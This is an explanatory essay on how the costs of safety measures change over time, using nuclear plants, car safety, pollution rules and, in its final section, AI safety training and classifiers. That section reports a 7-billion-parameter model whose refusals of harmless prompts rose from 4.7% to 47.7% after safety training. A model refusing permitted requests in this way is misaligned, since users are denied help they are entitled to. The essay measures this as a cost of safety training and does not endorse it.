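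An average across all plants could hide savings on particular designs, so the researchers also examined each design separately. Under a widely used industry guideline, costs should fall by 6% per doubling once utilities have installed 8 gigawatts of a design, or roughly eight large reactors. All four American designs that passed that mark became more expensive as utilities built more of them. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

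Nuclear costs rose as the industry gained experience, but that doesn't prove experience itself raised them, because wages, rules and public attitudes changed over the same years. The plants also differed, even within one "standard" design. They shared a reactor model, but much of the rest of the plant could vary from site to site.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 categories of cost for one type of plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, which cover support for construction such as head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll insurance, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. Direct costs, meaning the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself, accounted for the rest.

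Building work also slowed down. In 1987, workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour than in 1976. Productivity across the American construction industry also fell, but five to six times more slowly. Surveys of workers at nuclear sites found that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. They waited for tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to let another trade finish first.

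Boeing's managers had cut this kind of waiting when they built the B-17, and labour per aircraft fell steeply. Managers of nuclear sites evidently did not cut it. More recently, workers at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and the abandoned VC Summer project in South Carolina placed concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth of the speed industry guidelines assume.

### Rules that changed during construction

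In the 1970s and 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered a series of design changes to plants already under construction. The timing of such a rule can affect its cost much more than its content does. Suppose a new rule requires stronger supports for a set of pipes, which would add $1 million to the cost of a plant still being designed. If workers have already installed the pipes, the utility might pay another $4 million to remove the old supports and redo the engineering calculations. If the work also delays the opening by six months, and the utility has borrowed $2 billion at 8%, interest adds $80 million. Only $1 million of the $85 million pays for stronger supports, and the overnight cost, which excludes interest, includes only $5 million of it.

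A 1988 report from the government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used lists many causes of the rise in indirect costs. They include the rapid growth of safety rules and codes, owners' and designers' reactions to them, and rework after requirements changed. The report also lists inflexible quality checks, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale caused by the other problems. It does not give each cause's share of the increase.

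Plants that opened at about the same time, under the same regulator, differed greatly in cost. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two cost models of a 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987. One represents the typical American project, and the other represents a small group of well-run projects.

| | Well-run project | Typical project |
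|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost (1987 dollars) | $1.46 billion | $2.53 billion |
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |

The typical project cost 74% more than the well-run ones. Regulation could have contributed to the gap, because the typical project's builders may have had more finished work to redo when a rule changed. But the well-run projects show that a builder could finish a plant under the rules of the time for much less than most builders spent.

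Forsyth and colleagues also estimate who caused the extra cost. In their model, rework accounts for 48% of it, and the regulator is responsible for 36% of the overnight cost of rework. The second figure comes from their assumptions rather than from measurement. They assigned competence scores to the engineers and construction firms, calculated how much rework firms with those scores would cause, and attributed the rest to the regulator. Lower scores would have shifted blame from the regulator to the firms.

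Earlier research suggests that management greatly affects construction costs. The US Energy Information Administration found that overnight costs were 35% lower when the utility ran the construction itself. Another study found that costs fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. Some firms evidently learned from experience, even though the industry's average cost was rising.

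### Passive cooling and the thicker steel shell

A reactor's containment building is an airtight structure of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident and protects the reactor from impacts. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied it closely because it is the largest structure in the plant with strict safety requirements, and because published drawings gave its dimensions. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 80% of the increase came after 1987, when the American manufacturer Westinghouse replaced its older design with the AP1000.

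In an accident, a conventional nuclear plant depends on powered equipment such as pumps, and sometimes on quick action by its operators. The AP1000 reactor uses passive cooling, which relies more on natural forces. Air rises between the steel containment and the concrete building around it and carries heat away without pumping.

For this to work, engineers had to leave a gap between the steel and the concrete. In the old design, a thin steel liner sat against the concrete wall, and the two layers resisted pressure and impacts together. Once they were separated, each layer had to be strong enough by itself. Westinghouse made the steel five times as thick, which accounted for about 70% of the cost increase after 1987. The new design also allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly, but these savings were too small to offset the extra material. To keep the cost level, workers would have had to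 install steel ten times as fast.

Unlike the removal of scheduled overhauls from aircraft maintenance, the passive cooling redesign made a safety measure more expensive. It was also meant to reach a higher safety target by making the plant less dependent on its operators. The containment figures exclude any savings on pumps or backup power elsewhere in the plant, so they don't show whether passive cooling raised the total cost of safety.

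Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety work that directly slowed construction, such as inspections and quality checks. Research and development, including the new design, accounts for roughly another 30%, after subtracting what it saved. They attribute most of the rest to falling productivity that safety rules had not directly required.

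The 30% is not the share of nuclear costs that comes from regulation, though people sometimes quote it that way. It covers only the direct cost of the containment, which made up 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Doubling that cost would add only 3–4% to the total. The 30% also depends on the researchers' judgement about why work slowed down. It leaves out the thicker shell, which they count as research and development even though safety was one of the reasons for the new design, so the full effect of safety on containment costs was probably larger. Its effect on the cost of the whole plant remains unknown.

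Automated construction would cut the containment building's cost by an estimated 34% from its 2017 level, and stronger materials would cut it by an estimated 37%. Neither would return the cost to its 1976 level, because the design would still need two separate shells.

### France and the question of whether the rise is intrinsic

France avoided many of the conditions that people blame for high American costs. A single national utility, EDF, ordered the reactors and managed their construction. It began with a proven Westinghouse design, built reactors in large series and worked under fairly stable rules. From the 1970s on, it completed 58 pressurized-water reactors, which supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity by 2000.

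Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, found that costs rose even as France gained experience building reactors. EDF, the French utility, had not published what each reactor cost, so Grubler took its total spending in each year and spread it over the reactors then under construction. He estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first ones, after adjusting for inflation, with a range of 3 to 4.2 times depending on the assumptions. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 months for the last.

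Grubler asks whether rising costs are intrinsic to the technology. Reactors are large, complex and few, so builders rarely get to repeat the same work. Utilities tried to save money by ordering larger reactors, but these were more complicated and took longer to build. If this is right, nuclear plants lack the conditions that made airbags cheaper, and better institutions can slow the rise in cost but not stop it.

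The causes Grubler describes, however, were mostly choices. EDF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300 and then to about 1,500. French industry replaced parts of the Westinghouse design with its own and ended with the N4, an almost entirely new reactor, but built only four of them. EDF also slowed construction after 1981 to keep skilled workers employed when orders fell. Grubler thinks improved safety features had little influence on cost. A country that had kept building the original 900-megawatt model might have had a different cost record, although the temptation to improve and enlarge a design could be hard to resist.

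In 2012 the French national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used these figures and found that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of only about 1.5 from the first pair to the last. This result depends on the choice of end point, because the second-to-last pair, also of the N4 design, cost nearly twice as much as the first.

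A later study by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, added engineering expenses that EDF supplied separately.

| Study | Cost data | Rise in cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Grubler | EDF's yearly spending, spread over reactors under construction | 3.5 times |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | Audit figures, from the first pair to the last | 1.5 times |
| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel | Audit figures plus engineering expenses, from a 1980 pair to a 2000 pair | 2.4 times |

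All three estimates show a rise, but even the highest is far below the American one.

### Repeating one design with one builder

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined the French data with costs for American reactors to test which kinds of experience lower costs. They separated experience with a reactor model from experience at the architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant and coordinates its construction. Costs fell only when the same firm built the same model again. On average, the second unit cost 12.4% less than the first. (They derive this from an elasticity of 0.124, meaning that a 1% increase in experience lowers costs by 0.124%. Applied exactly to a doubling, that gives a saving nearer 8%.)

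Earlier reactors of the same model built by other firms did not clearly reduce costs. A firm's experience with different models slowed construction, which raised costs. Building a greater variety of models at the same time had a similar effect, possibly because regulators had more designs to assess and suppliers had to make more kinds of parts.

This helps explain why American "standard" designs became more expensive. The firm building an average American reactor had already completed about two of the same model, compared with about nine in France. Rapid cost increases from other causes could also hide a small saving from repetition in a chart of total costs.

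At nine French sites, EDF built a second pair of reactors of the same type as the first. According to the audit figures, the second pair was cheaper at five of those sites and more expensive at four, with an average saving of about 6%. Some of that saving could come from sharing roads, buildings and cooling works with the first pair. In the regression by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, repeating a type also lowered costs slightly, by about as much as costs were rising across the programme. Standardization in France seems to have held costs roughly level within a series, and EDF lost that benefit each time it changed to a new series.

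### The argument over other countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argued that researchers had drawn general conclusions from two countries. It collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

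South Korea is the study's strongest example, because its costs fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes in its summary of the study that Korea began by importing large foreign reactors and developed its own design only later. A single utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the plants. This fits the finding that savings come from one builder repeating one model.

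The study had challenged earlier work by Koomey, Hultman and Grubler. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), they objected that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during long delays. They also pointed out that the Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and that nobody had audited them independently, while the French audit figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses. In their reading, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era.

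Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries had been falling quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, when they began to rise. Koomey and colleagues doubted that the early decline was a useful guide to the costs of the 1,000-megawatt reactors that followed. Many of the early reactors were small demonstration plants, and American manufacturers sold others at a fixed price for the finished plant, which does not necessarily reflect what the manufacturer spent.

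In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction itself. That is a good reason to use overnight cost for judging whether builders are getting better. But a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total cost, because it has to pay the interest whatever causes a delay.

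Neither side has shown that rising costs are unavoidable or that countries can easily avoid them. Even Koomey and colleagues say that reactors have no single cost trend, and that each country's trend depends on its institutions, laws and technology. If Korea's figures are accurate, they disprove the claim that costs always rise, but one country's record is not enough to reliably predict falling costs elsewhere.

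### China

China has since become a larger test than South Korea. It had 58 reactors operating in 2024 and more than 30 under construction in 2025. In a 2025 *Nature* commentary, *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues compiled construction costs for Chinese plants from public sources. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since.

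Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to domestic supply chains. From the 1990s China imported reactors but used Chinese construction firms and gradually began making the simpler parts itself. Between 2005 and 2010 it moved on to complex, safety-critical components, while building about 30 reactors of two domestic models. Some Chinese-made parts, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Central planning also kept rules stable and limited the number of designs. A Chinese reactor typically takes five or six years to build, roughly half as long as a French or American one.

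The government also gives state-owned nuclear companies cheap loans. The loans can't directly explain a fall in overnight cost, which excludes interest, but they help the companies keep ordering reactors and so keep experienced teams together.

The saving from replacing imports is probably hard to repeat, because a country can make it only once for each part, and one that already makes its own components can't make it at all. This may be one reason why Chinese costs fell by half and then levelled off, although Liu and colleagues don't test that explanation. China's later record is arguably more relevant to the cost of safety. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, China adopted advanced safety features faster, and its overnight costs did not rise sharply. This suggests that a country with active builders and stable rules can meet a higher safety target without sharply higher costs,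 at least for a while.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Eash-Gates and colleagues noted in 2020 that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea were largely missing. Liu and colleagues warn that differences in inflation and exchange rates make direct comparisons between countries unreliable. They support their explanation with a chart showing that plants with more domestic content cost less, but Chinese firms gained experience over the same years that domestic content increased, so the chart can't separate the two effects. Their commentary also doesn't give separate costs for safety measures, so the Chinese record has the same gap as the American and French ones.

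### Two views of nuclear regulation

The American record gives a good deal of support to some people's view that nuclear regulations piled up with little regard to cost. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required more documents to prove that builders had followed safe practices. It had also begun to station its own inspectors at construction sites. Workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. If each rule seems reasonable by itself, nobody may notice how much time they take together.

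Others see the same rules as a response to real dangers. Three Mile Island was the worst nuclear accident in American history, and regulators would have been negligent to ignore it. Some checks also have to happen during construction. An inspector can't see a badly placed reinforcing bar once the concrete has set around it, and the wall may have to hold back radioactive gas decades later.

French data offer some support for this second view. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with fewer emergency shutdowns and unplanned losses of output had cost more to build, which suggests that some of the extra money bought safer plants. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that costs rose with the number of nuclear patents, which they attribute to inventors' focus on safety. Both results are correlations, and newer reactors could have been more expensive and more reliable for other reasons.

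Regulation after the accident also can't explain all of the rise in American costs. Costs were already rising before 1979, and according to Koomey and colleagues, 40% of the country's cancelled nuclear projects had been cancelled by then. In France, costs rose even though the rules were stable.

The two views conflict less if one considers a rule's timing separately from its strictness. A strict rule that engineers know about before they start adds mainly the cost of the protection. Changing the rule during construction adds demolition, redesign and delay, which cost a lot without making the plant safer. A regulator could avoid much of this waste by applying new rules only to plants not yet started. But if a rule corrects a serious fault, plants already under construction would then open with that fault.

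It is even harder to say whether the safety spending was worth it. NHTSA could compare the cost of car safety equipment with the deaths and injuries it prevented each year. Serious reactor accidents are so rare and so damaging that a similar calculation would depend mostly on an uncertain estimate of how likely they are.

### Changes to American rules in 2026

One radiation rule is closely tied to the cost of safety. Since the 1970s, the NRC has required nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive materials to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). They must stay below fixed dose limits and reduce doses further where practical.

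Under a rule like this, cheaper safety measures can lead to a larger total bill. Suppose a regulator considers it reasonable to spend up to $2,000 to avoid a certain amount of exposure. If the necessary shielding costs $3,000, the plant doesn't have to install it. If the price falls to $1,500, the plant has to install it and spends $1,500 more than before. With only a fixed dose limit, a plant already below the limit could ignore the cheaper shielding or use it to replace something more expensive. ALARA therefore ties the safety target to the cost of meeting it, and this is when the fourth premise of the argument from other industries is most likely to fail.

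In 2026 the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a graded approach, in which facilities must take stronger precautions as workers' doses get closer to the limits. McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reported for the Associated Press in July that the dose limits would stay the same. The proposal follows a 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to reform its rules, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear power. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In late August the NRC was still preparing the change, according to Brumfiel (2026), *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

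The health effects are uncertain. ALARA rests on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no completely safe level. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that researchers find it hard to test this model at low doses because they can't easily distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but without ALARA, people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

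It is too early to tell from completed plants whether the change saves money. Even if built as fast as reactors in China, a large reactor started in 2026 would not open until the early 2030s. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, expects little change at existing large plants and thinks the main benefit will go to companies designing small reactors, which could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. Clearer rules would reduce delay and engineering work, but dropping ALARA does not address the waiting, rework and poor site management that slowed American construction.

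## Whether early estimates of safety costs are too high

A safety measure can seem to get cheaper because the first estimate of its cost was too high. Suppose a regulator predicts that a device will add $500 to the price of a car, and it adds $200 from the day it goes on sale. Anyone comparing the predicted cost with the actual cost sees a 60% fall, although nobody has improved the device. An estimate that is too low can hide a real fall, because a cost that drops every year may still be higher than the estimate.

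### Air bags

NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated that air bags, if mass-produced, would cost car buyers $220 for the driver alone or $320 for the whole front row. Seven years earlier, the government had expected prices of $50 for the driver's side or $100 for the whole front in 440,000 cars that Ford and General Motors had agreed to build as a demonstration. The companies abandoned the plan in June 1977, when a new transportation secretary decided to require automatic protection in all cars.

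The table adjusts these figures for inflation using US consumer prices and adds the cost from NHTSA's later teardown studies. A broader price index would lower the two older figures by about 15–20%.

| Front air bags, driver and passenger | Original dollars | 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Planned price, 1977 | $100 | $420 |
| NHTSA's estimate, 1984 | $320 | $790 |
| Cost in an average 2019 car | – | $365 |

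Air bags became 13% cheaper if the comparison starts in 1977, and 54% cheaper if it starts in 1984. The 1977 figure is the weaker starting point because it was a price set for a programme meant to win over the public, and it may not have covered the carmakers' costs.

The measured learning rate for driver air bags, 7%, helps show how much of the 54% fall was real. If cumulative output doubled eight times, from about 1.5 million vehicles to 380 million, practice and better designs would have cut the cost by 44%. A later cost of $365 would then imply an early cost of about $650, which is close enough to NHTSA's estimate to suggest that most of the fall was real. This calculation is approximate because the learning rate is based on only two dates and later air bags were more sophisticated.

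Industry's estimate was much further off. According to GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), an audit for Congress, industry analysts had expected a driver's air bag to cost at least $500, compared with NHTSA's $220. The industry figure is more than $1,200 in 2019 dollars, over three times the eventual cost of both front air bags. A cost record that began with that figure would show a very large fall, but much of it would be the correction of a bad estimate.

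In 1992 models, prices for a driver's air bag started at $224. NHTSA had estimated $220, equivalent to about $300 by then after inflation, so the cheapest air bags cost less than the agency had predicted. Others cost far more, and GAO could not determine whose estimate was more accurate, because carmakers included most safety equipment in a car's base price and the price of an option depends on competition as well as cost.

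The two sides also assumed different production volumes. NHTSA assumed runs of at least 300,000 cars, but carmakers said most of their models sold in smaller numbers. Suppose an air bag costs $30 million to develop and $150 per car to make. The total cost per car is $250 if the company sells 300,000 cars and $650 if it sells 60,000. Both figures are correct, but someone who quotes $650 as the early estimate and $250 as the later result will report a 62% fall that comes entirely from the difference in volume.

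NHTSA's estimates could also be too low. It predicted that an extra brake light in the rear window would cost $4.13 to $7.07, while industry predicted $8 to $17. When NHTSA later examined the lights carmakers had fitted, it found an average cost of about $9. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which got its figures from manufacturers, put it at $27. The "actual" cost of a safety measure is often another estimate, and it can depend as much as the original prediction on who supplies the data.

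### Predicted and actual costs of regulations

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The paper counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 25% of the actual cost. Predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

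EPA and OSHA estimates of unit cost, such as the cost per factory or per ton of pollution, however, were often accurate. When they were wrong, they were about as likely to be too low as too high.

Total cost is unit cost multiplied by quantity, and many of the errors in early estimates were in the quantity. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If only 60 factories comply, the total is $12 million, even though the agency predicted the cost per factory exactly. The rule also provides less protection, so safety has not become cheaper.

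An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), describes cases of this kind. Steel companies spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. OSHA had expected employers to meet a rule on lead by cleaning the air in their plants. They relied largely on protective gear for workers instead, and lead levels in the plants remained extremely high years later.

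Agencies did overestimate unit costs for one group of rules, those that charge companies for pollution or let them trade permits to pollute. They overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the earlier version. Under these rules a company can look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, and regulators cannot easily predict what it will find.

The best-known example is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but by early 1999 companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Some of the difference came from improvements. Pollution-control equipment removed about 95% of the gas, compared with the 80–85% forecasters had assumed, and old boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal than forecasters had expected. But forecasters had also missed about two million tons of reductions that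 would have happened without the programme, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

An early estimate can also be accurate for the technology available at the time. In 1986, when the EPA first analysed a phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the coolant HFC-134a. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners used it. A ban in 1986 might well have cost as much as the agency predicted. Harrington and colleagues point out that industry objections can delay a rule until the technology improves. The rule then turns out to be cheap, which makes the original warning look exaggerated.

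### Whether the errors show a bias

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of regulatory costs and found none in which underestimates outnumbered overestimates. The margin was sometimes small. In a 2005 review by the Office of Management and Budget, 16 of 40 predictions were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. The surveys also overlap, since that review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

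None of these surveys used a random sample. Researchers could include a rule only if someone had later studied its cost, and people are more likely to study a famous rule or a spectacular mistake. Economists also like to study permit trading, which probably explains why a third of the rules in the 1999 version relied on such incentives. Coverage remains thin. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of just 13 major EPA rules.

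Selection could bias the results in the other direction too. If an agency drops a rule because its predicted cost is too high, nobody finds out what it would have cost. The adopted rules will therefore include a larger share whose costs the agency underestimated. This makes it a little more striking that overestimates outnumber underestimates, but nobody knows how strong the effect is.

Simpson's main objection is that even unbiased predictions can be too high most of the time. Suppose nine rules cost $80 million each and a tenth costs $280 million. If an agency predicts the average, $100 million, for every rule, its predictions will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

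Average ratios of estimated to actual cost can mislead in a similar way. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, $100 million is an unbiased prediction. That prediction is twice the actual cost in one case and two-thirds of it in the other, so the average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

Simpson tested for bias by comparing predicted and actual costs for 18 regulations in four countries. The fitted line had a slope of 0.95, close to the 1 expected from unbiased predictions. With so few regulations, though, the data are also compatible with actual costs about a fifth lower than predicted. Individual predictions ranged from about a fifth to 11 times the actual cost, so cutting every estimate by a standard percentage would still leave most of them badly wrong.

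### Scrubbers, which cost more before they cost less

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, usually with a mixture of limestone and water. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004) note in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* that there is little demand for such equipment unless governments require it. Scrubbers therefore show whether costs fall even when buyers would rather not have the product.

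To separate reductions in equipment cost from differences in the task, the study compared designs for one standard job, removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. The capital cost fell by 11% for each doubling of the world's scrubber capacity. For equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, the learning rate was 12%. Both rates are higher than for most of the car parts NHTSA measured, but below the 16% median for energy technologies. Regulation can evidently create a market in which costs fall at a fairly ordinary pace.

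This learning rate is for a fixed safety target. Later scrubbers could remove 98–99% of the gas, and regulators often tightened the rules for new plants to match, so the curve does not show whether those plants spent less.

The cost curve for scrubbers also leaves out the first few years. *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004) starts the curve at a 1976 cost of $254 per kilowatt, or $127 million for the standard plant. Estimates from the early 1970s were considerably lower. According to *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011), engineers had assumed that cheap materials would be adequate and that problems such as corrosion would be easy to control. The first scrubbers proved unreliable, and redesigning them raised the cost as much as fivefold.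 Costs began to fall only in the 1980s.

At a learning rate of 11%, meaning that costs fall 11% each time capacity doubles, reversing a fivefold cost increase takes about 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase in capacity. A forecaster who had applied the correct learning rate to the first estimate would have been wrong for decades.

Other technologies also became more expensive at first, as scrubbers did. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2007), in *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants*, examined seven technologies and found that costs rose early on for four of them. They had no information on early costs for the other three. Costs rose mainly because early designs performed poorly or broke down. Costs can also rise again later. A survey of utilities in Power Magazine found significant increases in the capital cost of scrubbers.

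When an early cost estimate is too high, correcting it can look like learning, as happened with equipment for removing nitrogen oxides. The equipment's expected annual running cost fell by more than 80% over 13 years, which implies a learning rate of 28%. The biggest running cost was replacing the catalyst, the material that makes the chemical reaction work. The earliest estimates relied mostly on manufacturers' guarantees, which typically covered one year, but later estimates assumed that catalysts would last more than four times as long. Catalysts did improve, and their price halved in the 1990s. But part of the fall in expected cost came from replacing a cautious guarantee with operating experience, so Rubin and colleagues treat 28% as an upper limit.

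### Who gains from a wrong estimate

Companies facing a new rule have a reason to overestimate its cost, since a high estimate may weaken or delay the rule. But GAO found that carmakers seldom argued against safety rules on cost, partly because they did not want to appear opposed to saving lives. A carmaker that tried to block a safety standard because of its cost also had to publish detailed cost information, and none had tried since at least 1980.

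Some companies benefit from a low estimate of safety costs. Early developers of scrubbers were optimistic about their own processes. DuPont held patents on possible substitutes for CFCs, so a phase-out could have increased its sales.

Harrington and colleagues found no general pattern of EPA or OSHA underestimating costs, even though low estimates could help regulators get their rules adopted. Some of the agencies' procedures push estimates up. An agency may have to convince a court that companies can comply using existing technology, so it cannot count on future inventions. It may also soften a rule shortly before publication without recalculating the cost.

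Groups that campaign for stricter rules have a reason to collect overestimates and ignore underestimates. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Formaldehyde Standard Evidence* recommends a chart of predicted and actual costs as a guide to "the industry's history of exaggeration." The cases in such a collection may all be accurate, but they don't show how often predictions are too high.

Cost estimates for public construction projects tend to be too low. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eight American cities in which local officials grossly underestimated the cost of new rail lines. Officials and contractors wanted the projects to go ahead, and a low estimate helped them. A company that has to obey a regulation usually wants to stop it, so it has a reason to estimate high. A reader can often guess the direction of an error by asking whether the person who made the estimate wanted the spending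 to happen.

### Reading the cost of a prototype

An estimate based on a prototype can be too high because the development costs are spread over a few hand-built units. It can also be too low because a prototype may not have to run for years, work in every customer's conditions or fit in with the rest of the product. Engineers learned this when they moved from pilot scrubbers to full-size ones.

Suppose a prototype safety device costs $1,000, and mass production would cut that to $300. In service, the device turns out to need a backup sensor and more testing, which add $400, so the first reliable version costs $700. The prototype's cost would have been too high an estimate, but a forecaster who allowed only for mass production would have expected less than half the actual cost.

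A forecaster is safer starting a learning curve with the first version of a device that meets its safety target in ordinary use. Before that version exists, the forecaster should give a wide range and allow for costs to rise at first. The same applies to AI safety measures that researchers have tried only in experiments. An estimate should also include the assumed production volume and exactly what the device has to do. Without those details, nobody can tell later whether the cost fell or the estimate was wrong.

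## What safety measures in AI have cost since 2022

Since 2022, AI developers and researchers have measured the cost of a few safety measures more than once. The cost fell most for classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. In February 2025, Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run its model. By January 2026, a redesigned version added about 1%.

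Researchers have also reduced how much ability small models lose in safety training. But Anthropic decided it needed more protection when it released a much more capable model in June 2026. It began diverting most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, and customers complained.

### Ability lost in safety training

In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by rewarding answers people preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI then used the standard remedy of mixing general training text back in. The model recovered much of the lost performance, and people liked its answers as much as before, but it still trailed GPT-3 on some tests. Including this step, InstructGPT's training used about 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's.

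The losses were much larger in small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) first taught models to reason, which made them less safe. Safety training then restored the models' safety but weakened their reasoning.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy safety training removed from s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with about seven billion parameters. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and handled 38.3% of harmful requests safely. Training it on short refusals that Huang's group had collected raised the safety score to 99.5% but cut average accuracy to 18.5%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. The original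 model, before reasoning training turned it into s1.1-7B, averaged 40.2%, so safety training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text that other models had written. They had s1.1-7B rewrite each safety example in its own words and kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on its instructions. They tried this on three collections of examples.

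| Safety examples | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Huang's) | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

R1-ACT gives the clearest comparison because the safety score did not change. The loss of accuracy fell from 36.7 points to 15.5. With DirectRefusal, the loss fell further, from 39.3 points to 9.1, but the model also became slightly less safe, which may explain part of the improvement. A company selling the model would notice even a 9.1-point loss.

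Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure itself. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. If the direction that improves safety, s, partly opposes the direction that improves reasoning, r, their method removes the opposing part:

corrected s = s − (min(0, s·r) / |r|²) × r

Here s·r is the dot product of the two directions, which is negative when they conflict. In a toy model with two parameters, let r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is −0.6, so the corrected step is (0, 0.8). If the step is small, it still makes the model safer but no longer moves it away from better reasoning.

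They tested this on three small open models and on DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

| Model size (parameters) | Test | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Average of five | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | Average of five | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | Average of five | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 671 billion | General knowledge only | 86.6% | 85.3% |

The loss of ability is close to zero, though the small gains mean little because one of the five tests has only 30 problems. A single extra correct answer on that test accounts for nearly half of the smallest model's improvement.

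Sun, Liu and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Rewarding it for answering harmless prompts brought this down to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The ability scores in the table seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because that version and the model in the table have identical safety scores. An alignment tax based only on test scores would be 0.7 points for that version, which leaves out the increase in refusals. For the largest model, the training took 500 steps on 1,024 chips.

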